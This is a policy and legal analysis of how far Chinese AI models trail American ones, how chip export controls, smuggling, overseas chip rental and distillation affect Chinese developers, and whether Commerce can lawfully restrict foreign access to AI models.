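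A model that is half a year behind can still help an attacker. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, although no one was defending the simulated network. On October 29 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, working from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, the lag mainly measures how long defenders have to prepare before an ability that only closed models have becomes available to everyone.

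### Why the figures differ

| Tester and date | Model | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model each day | General index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
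| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese models look closest on everyday work. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 ranked second on a leaderboard where people vote on models' web-development work, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 scored 1,593, behind Fable 5 with 1,654 but ahead of GPT-5.5 and every version of Opus 4. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 61-point gap means voters would prefer Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 about 59 per cent of the time. Voters can judge whether a website looks good and works, but their votes don't show which model is better at much harder tasks.

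Many customers care most about everyday work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas it says nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. In its account, Chinese companies became serious commercial competitors only in the summer of 2026.

Some headlines also express the gap as a percentage of a score, which is hard to interpret. On October 5, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The 2.3-point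 difference could represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how quickly scores have been rising. It and Epoch's estimate, published 11 days later, that Chinese models are six to seven months behind in hacking could therefore both be right.

Changes to a benchmark can also change the measured gap. SemiAnalysis reports that Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 in August, the same score Fable 5 had in June. By late November, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In between, American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. The scores do not show how much each change contributed. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months if Chinese developers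 lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

Training aimed at benchmarks probably makes Chinese models look better than they are. Training a model on tasks like those in a public test can raise its score by more than its general ability. American developers can do this too, but Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because developers of open models work harder on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the 3.4-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index, the true lag would be more than six months, close to CAISI's overall figure.

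Private tests can underrate Chinese models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run the models through outside hosting companies, which may set them up badly. CAISI avoided this by hosting the models itself, which is a good reason to trust its results more than most.

Public comparisons may also leave out the best American models, which makes the current American advantage look smaller. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and Epoch cannot rank a model that has too few public test results. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5.

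GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.2, so its lag in months depends on when an American company first had a model of that quality. Stronger models that appeared later don't affect the lag. An unreleased American model would make it longer if that model reached the level of GPT-5.2 before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

### Users, computing power and military use

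People who say that China is close may be thinking of something other than test scores. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Washington mixes up model performance with other supposed Chinese advantages, such as electricity, talent and the number of users. China can be ahead in one of these areas and well behind in another.

Chinese companies are catching up in user numbers, The Business Times reports, partly because their models are cheap. On tasks that both models reliably solved, AISI spent $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $12.50 and $0.28. But Opus is expensive. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two. Many customers will choose a cheap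 model that is good enough, so Chinese companies could gain users without catching up in ability.

China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. Rubin also has twice as much memory. China could compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could make enough. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that extra power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks.

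There is little evidence on military use. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind. According to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation with a critical introduction, the report concluded that the models could already support intelligence analysis and help plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely.

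The benchmarks in that report include tests of software engineering, which measure little about how well an army uses AI. A military that used a six-month-old model well could gain more from AI than one that had a better model but hardly used it. Whether the winner of the AI race will have global military superiority, as Jim Banks claims, depends on more than which country has the best model.

### Whether China is catching up

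Members of Congress who say Chinese developers are months behind are right about general ability, as far as anyone has measured. The claim that the two countries are level is true only for some everyday coding and question-answering. The tests don't support the claim that China is about to take the lead in general ability, and they can't show whether it is close in military use.

Whether the gap is closing is less clear. AISI's results suggest that it narrowed for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's results suggest that the general gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The earlier average is a poor guide to China because, for part of that period, the leading open models included American ones such as Meta's Llama 2. CAISI reported in May that the American lead had tended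 to be about eight months, and its estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 is too close to that to establish a trend.

If the gap stayed at six months, Congress would still have to decide whether that is enough. Qian asked a similar question of people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls so that the United States would have room to slow its own AI development. None of them had a clear answer.

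## Whether limits on chips slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers seem to be short of chips, and the shortage seems to slow them. But until late 2026 they could make up for much of the shortage by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the answers of American models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets the overseas rentals.

### How a shortage slows a developer

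Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months, so a developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for a large one. It can also run fewer of the small experiments that researchers use to test changes to a model's design and data before a large training run. With half the chips, they can test roughly half as many ideas, and they may miss a change that would have reduced the computing power needed for the large run.

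Developers also need chips to serve their customers. A model runs calculations for every question, and it runs far more when it works on a coding task for an hour than when it answers in a sentence. A developer with a popular product has to divide its chips between paying users and its own researchers.

Export limits work slowly because chips last for years. A chip that a Chinese company bought in 2024 can still train models in 2027. A ban on sales keeps the stock of chips from growing but does not shrink it, so it constrains a developer most when the developer wants to train a much larger model than its last one. The Chinese models that testers examined in 2026 were trained on chips that their developers had acquired or rented over several years. How close those models came to US models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of restrictions adopted that year.

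### How many chips each side has

David Feith's June 2026 Senate testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that estimated 2026 chip production in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. It put US production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 per cent as much.

Feith's testimony also includes an estimate that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s. On BIS's measure of performance, a B300 counts for about 3.4 H100s, so Huawei's output in 2026 would add between 11 and 28 per cent to that total. American output in 2026 would be on the order of ten times China's total at the end of 2025.

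The comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate has a very wide range and the figure for Huawei leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. American production also differs from what American developers have, since companies ship many of the chips abroad, some to data centres with Chinese customers. Even if the true Chinese figures were three times as high, the imbalance would still be very large.

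Huawei's chips are also worse. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

### Strong models from fewer chips

Despite this imbalance, the best Chinese models were only four to eight months behind in general ability. They should have been much further behind if computing power decided everything. Jensen Huang's view that the restrictions have not slowed China rests on this kind of evidence.

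Chinese developers have learned to get more from each chip. In late November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A smaller model generally costs less to train and run. The scarcity of chips may have encouraged this work by giving developers more reason to economise.

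But Z.ai was also preparing GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. It would have had little reason to build a model that large if its new design made size unnecessary. More efficient methods also help companies with many chips, and once a method is public, American developers can use it on far larger machines.

Matching the leading developer's models is also easier than building them first. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year, and followers know from the leader's results that the level is achievable. A company with a tenth of the chips could therefore stay months rather than years behind, though it would have more trouble taking the lead.

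Alibaba's accounts also partly support the sceptics. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent in the quarter to September 2026, as CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports, and the company's capital spending rose 60 per cent. The controls had not stopped Alibaba from expanding, but they may have limited the expansion, since one consultant told CNA that Alibaba still had a lot of "untapped demand" from Chinese companies.

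### Smuggling and a year of uncertain rules

Smugglers typically ship chips to a country where the sale is legal and then move them on to China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Those imports alone do not prove smuggling, because data centres in the region also needed chips to rent to Chinese customers, which their operators believed was legal. The article says some chips probably did go on to China, but questions why anyone would smuggle them when renting seemed lawful.

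Renting and smuggling chips are partly substitutes, so limits on renting give Chinese companies more reason to smuggle. This is a practical argument for adopting the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement alongside those limits.

Some Chinese companies may have obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries without smuggling. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS did not intend to drop the older requirement for a licence to supply chips to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies are located. But the announcement left doubt about whether that requirement still applied, and sellers had a year to take advantage of the doubt.

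Commerce closed the opening with guidance posted on May 31, 2026, after an anonymous paper circulated in Washington warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way, which would be comparable to the low end of the estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. However, the figure comes from one person, and Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it because Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter. If hundreds of thousands of chips did reach Chinese subsidiaries, it is unclear who sold them.

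NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had and did not cut off servicing. Chinese companies kept the chips they bought during that year.

### Rented chips

Renting gave Chinese developers large numbers of the newest chips in working data centres, which neither smuggling nor licensed sales could reliably offer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

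BIS discouraged some of this business without banning it outright. In its May 2025 guidance, it told suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies in such data centres as a "red flag", a sign that the chips might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that saw no such use could reasonably think it was free to proceed.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that a Chinese company could not buy Blackwell chips and could reportedly buy no more than 75,000 H200s under licence, but could rent Blackwells without a cap. This supports Feith's suggestion that renting had reduced Chinese interest in the H200 licences.

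Nobody outside the Chinese developers and the data centre operators they rented from knows how much computing power they rented. Researchers can estimate how many chips Chinese factories make and how many arrive from abroad, but rental contracts leave little public evidence. In October 2026, according to CNA, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. That figure is a projection of how fast the rental business would have grown.

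### Training on American models' answers

Distillation reduces the need for chips in another way. The developer of a strong "teacher" model has already used the computing power needed to make it good at a difficult task. Another developer can send the teacher many such tasks, keep the useful answers and train its own "student" model on them. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction is that one expensive query can be put to repeated use.

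A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation on a small scale. The researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's open-weight models. They warned that developers who depended too much on distillation might neglect original work and have to wait for others' breakthroughs.

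According to The Business Times, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Chinese companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had done this through almost 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude. That is more than 18,000 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, though the developers might have discarded many of the answers. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

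US Commerce officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique, which is true, and that they were open to acting where it involved theft, NDTV reports. They made no firm commitments. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

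Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly right, because a developer can design a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model how much each contributed.

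Anthropic's count of the answers that developers may have collected doesn't measure what they learned from them, so it doesn't settle how much distillation helped. The delays reported after American companies began to block the practice are more informative. One person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late. Another source said that similar safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, distillation mattered enough that losing some of it delayed a leading model by weeks or months.

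Distillation cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips for its own training. It works best for transferring selected skills to a smaller model, which can be enough for a military user. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some compiled by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, and found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained specialised models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). Such models can run locally on modest hardware, so a limit on advanced chips does little to prevent their use.

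Congress's main bills do not deal with distillation. The measures bound for the defence package cover chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power, but a company that distils a model needs only an account with the model's developer or a reseller. So far American companies have done most of the blocking themselves.

### The rule on remote access

The November rule is meant to reduce Chinese use of American chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the rule's text, the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule puts the obligation on those who supply and run the data centres rather than ordering Chinese companies to stop renting.

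A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

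2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Each H200 counts for 15,832 towards a data centre's limit of 12 million, so the 758th takes it over. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, which are newer chips, would also exceed the limit. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so four racks would exceed it.

A data centre with 12 million TPP is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 8 bits, it can perform 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. Assuming a developer used 40 per cent of that capacity, it would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS used for a frontier model in its abandoned control on model weights. Under this limit, Chinese companies could run models and train small ones, but could not train a model that competes with the best.

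Because a company might rent 700 chips in each of ten places, BIS adds up the access at "linked" data centres, including those connected only digitally, if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A developer would have to connect ten sites in this way to train one large model across them, but it might find it easier to spread its customers' questions over separate sites. The rule is therefore probably better at limiting training than the use of finished models.

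Suppliers must also ask who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about who owns the companies it serves, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The control still applies after a chip is delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes provisions under which an operator may need a licence to switch a cluster from Japanese to Chinese customers, even if the chips stay where they are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also necessary when someone else uses the chips to train models for a covered company, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement by hiring a Singaporean firm to do its training.

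BIS now also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where it sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert them: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies whatever the customer plans to do with the chips. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month, but they must still follow the limit on serving Chinese customers.

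The rule also has large gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Chinese companies can still rent those chips, which is why John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer want cloud companies to identify such customers. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content to users, and ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommendation systems. BIS would have to make sure that companies did not also use chips rented for recommendations to train language models.

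BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it is uncertain how strict the limit will be in practice. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not include the criteria. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. It is unclear what happens if BIS has not answered by then.

BIS (2026), which will make these decisions, announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If BIS was reluctant, it could weaken the rule by approving many applications, as it approved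 many for H200s.

Lawyers also question some of the rule's legal claims. WilmerHale says BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS now also maintains that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence whenever a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them did not know about it, and Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past deals can be contested. If a court rejected BIS's authority, the rental market could reopen, so Congress would strengthen the control considerably by writing it into law.

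### The first weeks under the rule

Chinese companies reacted quickly. On November 18 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Lau and Wu had a reason not to exaggerate, because such statements could lower the value of their companies, although executives sometimes blame outside events for disappointing results.

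Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company usually releases a major model every six months, but expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The same person said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe, where the data-centre limit applies but the extra requirement for the five countries does not.

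Chinese companies also began moving spending to domestic chipmakers, as Nvidia had warned. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering shifting up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and computing to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes.

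But the suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has had trouble expanding, and the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at Samsung or the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC suspended some of the designers' orders and steered them towards much older production methods. Three of the newspaper's sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI to slow.

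As Nvidia argues, a ban sends Huawei customers and money, but for the next year or two Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the ones its customers have lost. The ban therefore reduces China's computing power in the short run. The extra revenue might help Huawei catch up over five or ten years, but events in the first weeks of the rule cannot show whether it will.

### Judging the effect without a comparison

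Measuring how much the controls have slowed China requires knowing how it would have done without them, which no one can observe. A comparison with the years before the 2022 controls doesn't help much, because AI changed too quickly and the US government kept changing the rules. Even without controls, Chinese companies would have had to compete with American ones for Nvidia's output and might not have got all the chips they wanted.

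Companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage than the quality of their models. Moonshot is unlikely to have built its training around foreign data centres if it could get enough good chips at home. Together with Lau's remarks and the redirected budgets, this is strong evidence that chips matter to Chinese developers. It doesn't show how many months the shortage has delayed them. The small gap between Chinese and American models suggests that the delay was modest while smuggling, renting and distillation were all available.

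The November rule offers a partial experiment because it suddenly cut off the rented chips that developers had relied on. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so on its old schedule the next would come in January 2027. A long delay would suggest that rented chips mattered a great deal, but would not be enough to prove it. American companies were tightening their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, and Moonshot's sources say that this slowed the company too.

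Comparing Chinese developers with one another would better separate the effects of the two measures. The safeguards against distillation affect all those that distil American models, but the rule mainly hurts those that train on chips abroad. If Moonshot falls behind Chinese rivals that train at home, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. If they all slow down, distillation may have mattered more than Congress has assumed, and the chip bills would not address much of the problem.

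## Whether access to a model can be controlled as an export

Chip limits make it harder for China to build its own models, but a Chinese intelligence officer needs only an account to use an American one. In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department tried to prevent such use by treating it as an export. The legal basis for this is doubtful when users receive only a model's answers, and stronger when they receive its weights. Such a control can give defenders a few months, and its value depends largely on how they use that time.

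### The two powers in the order

Howard Lutnick's letter relied on a statute and a regulation, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The statute, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, covers emerging and foundational technologies. Under FindLaw's text of it, the Commerce Secretary must control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That wording clearly allows a letter to a single company.

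The word "identified" is harder for Commerce to satisfy. Under subsection (a) (official text on GovInfo), the President runs a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment. Lutnick sent his letter three days after Anthropic released the models, and National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Commerce could argue that "interim" lets it act before the agencies finish. But the sentence allows interim controls only on technology the agencies have already identified, so "interim" more naturally means "until BIS publishes a regulation".

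The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, requires no such process. According to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau can notify a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR. It can do so only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or one of several other countries. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

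Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly notes that Commerce has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, but that those letters concerned particular customers in China.

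Commerce's best reply is that the regulation covers Chinese and Russian military-intelligence users "wherever located". An officer can open an account from Seoul or London as easily as from Beijing, so the risk exists in every country. This explains why the order was so broad, but it leads to odd results. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. Applied literally, that policy would have required officials to presume against a Canadian hospital's application because a Chinese military-intelligence officer might also want the model.

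### Whether a remote user receives an export

Both powers apply only if the model is something export law covers and using it counts as an export. Export law covers commodities, software and technology. The abandoned 2025 rule controlled model weights, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, which Mayer Brown describes as a first. Under ECRA, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and his letter did not identify that item. The EAR's definition of the term mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed.

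Commerce could fix this defect fairly easily by writing a better definition. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical criteria under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Commerce would find it harder to show that a customer who sends questions to a server in the United States receives an export, because BIS has repeatedly advised companies that similar services are not exports.

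BIS (2009) answered a company that asked about renting out computing power for storing data and running programs. According to DeButts (2014), the answer was that the service falls outside the regulations as long as the provider doesn't export controlled software or technology. In 2011 BIS considered cloud companies' foreign technical staff, and Burns (2013) sums up its view as "no problem", since the cloud provider is not an exporter. BIS (2014) considered online stores whose customers use an application on the store's servers without downloading it. DeButts reads that opinion as confirming that letting customers use software only in the cloud is not an export, even if the software is controlled.

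A customer using Fable 5 over the internet looks much like the customer in the 2014 opinion. BIS can change its advice, and partly did so in November for rented chips. But that rule covered chips that suppliers had sent abroad, whereas a model on a server in Virginia has not left the country.

The government could also distinguish a model from ordinary software by its output. If a model writes a working exploit for a user in Beijing, or explains how to make a controlled machine, the answer crosses the border and may be controlled software or technology. The 2009 opinion does not rule out this argument. However, the argument only supports controlling particular answers, and most answers contain nothing that export law restricts.

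Commerce has a better case for controlling access by some of Anthropic's foreign employees. An engineer who can inspect the weights or source code receives the technology, as in an ordinary deemed export, but a salesperson who only types questions into the model receives no more than a customer does.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power now. The bill alone is weak evidence for this, because it has not become law and members often support a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. The Foundation for American Innovation described the ENFORCE Act as a bill of this kind.

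BIS's own conduct matters more, because BIS pushed for the bill, as WilmerHale notes. A court would probably ask why BIS had requested a power it now says it already had. Passing the bill would settle whether BIS can control access to items subject to the EAR, but not necessarily whether it can control access to models, because BIS would still have to show that a model is such an item.

### A lawsuit that ended early

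The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. It asked the judge to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

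The government could have replied that Lutnick had left Americans free to use the model and that it was Anthropic that had cut Legion off. But Legion also had employees in Canada, and the order covered them directly.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and a week later *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily withdrawn its claims. The court therefore never had to decide the question, and Commerce can use its reading of the law again without having had to defend it. A short order is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge has considered the arguments.

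### Model weights and free speech

Even a clear statute might conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very difficult for the government to require permission before someone publishes (a "prior restraint"). The closest precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the State Department regulated strong encryption as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. He sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech. Justice Department lawyers had also concluded that requiring a license to publish cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional without meaningful safeguards, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality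 Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*.

A programmer can read source code like Bernstein's and learn the author's idea from it, but a file of weights consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote to express anything. This difference may be decisive. *Software is Speech* (2026), published by Coin Center, a group that advocates for cryptocurrency developers, rejects the distinction. It argues that publishing software and data is protected in any technical form, and that no Supreme Court precedent gives "functional" code less protection.

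*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. When a government licenses speech, courts usually look for a prompt decision and a chance to challenge a refusal in court. Lutnick's letters offered neither criteria nor an appeal, so they would be a poor template for licensing the publication of weights.

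A case about files for making guns suggests how judges might treat the risk of releasing model weights. According to the University of Richmond, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused to let the files' publisher put them online while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the files could not be recalled once they were online, so a mistaken release would do permanent harm, while a mistaken delay would restrict speech only temporarily. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The same reasoning would apply to weights, which also cannot be recalled once released.

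These arguments matter most to a company that wants to publish its model's weights. Anthropic wanted to keep its weights secret and sell a service, so the encryption cases would have helped it less than the objection that nothing had been exported. The reasoning about irreversible harm would not have helped the government much either, since Anthropic can switch off its service at any time.

### The controls that remain

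The November 2026 rule removed the control list's entry for weights, and BIS has not published a replacement. The rule gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes that power as covering items that might go to a restricted data centre, which would not include a customer's account with Anthropic.

Until November, Commerce could have resumed enforcing the old entry without a new rule or public notice, as National Law Review pointed out in July. It has now given up that option. That matters little for an order like the one in June, because the old entry covered the transfer of weights but not API use.

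Some general rules still apply. A developer that knowingly sent its weights to the GRU would need a licence under section 744.22, assuming that weights are subject to the EAR. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement by letter. Unlike a chip designer, who can check a product's performance against published thresholds, a model developer has no published threshold to check and may learn that it needs a licence only from a letter after release.

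### Checking who the user is

A licence for "foreign persons" requires the developer to know each user's nationality, which an internet service does not normally need. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a user can disguise it. Even an accurate location would not show whether Lutnick's order applied to a user, because the order covered a French engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris.

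Anthropic could ask customers for passports, but many of them are companies with thousands of staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes other obstacles to identifying users. A company may have built the model into its sales platform or programming tools, where employees use it without logging in to Anthropic. Autonomous agents may send it requests with no person involved at that moment. Some customers reach the model through another company's cloud service, and some systems switch to the newest model automatically. In each case the developer knows which customer a request came from but not who caused it.

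On June 26, Commerce issued a list of approved institutions and stopped asking about individuals, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation was using the model. Such a list is workable for a model like Mythos 5, which has a few hundred vetted users. Applying one to a public product would require Anthropic to stop offering it to the public.

Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up an American company, and nearly all the foreigners the order excluded had no connection to one. Checking what customers do with the model would catch more misuse per person excluded, but developers would have to watch their users closely. Reddie warns that this makes companies, whose commercial interests may differ from the public's, "de facto gatekeepers" of strategically important technology.

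### Stolen weights, ordinary accounts and copied answers

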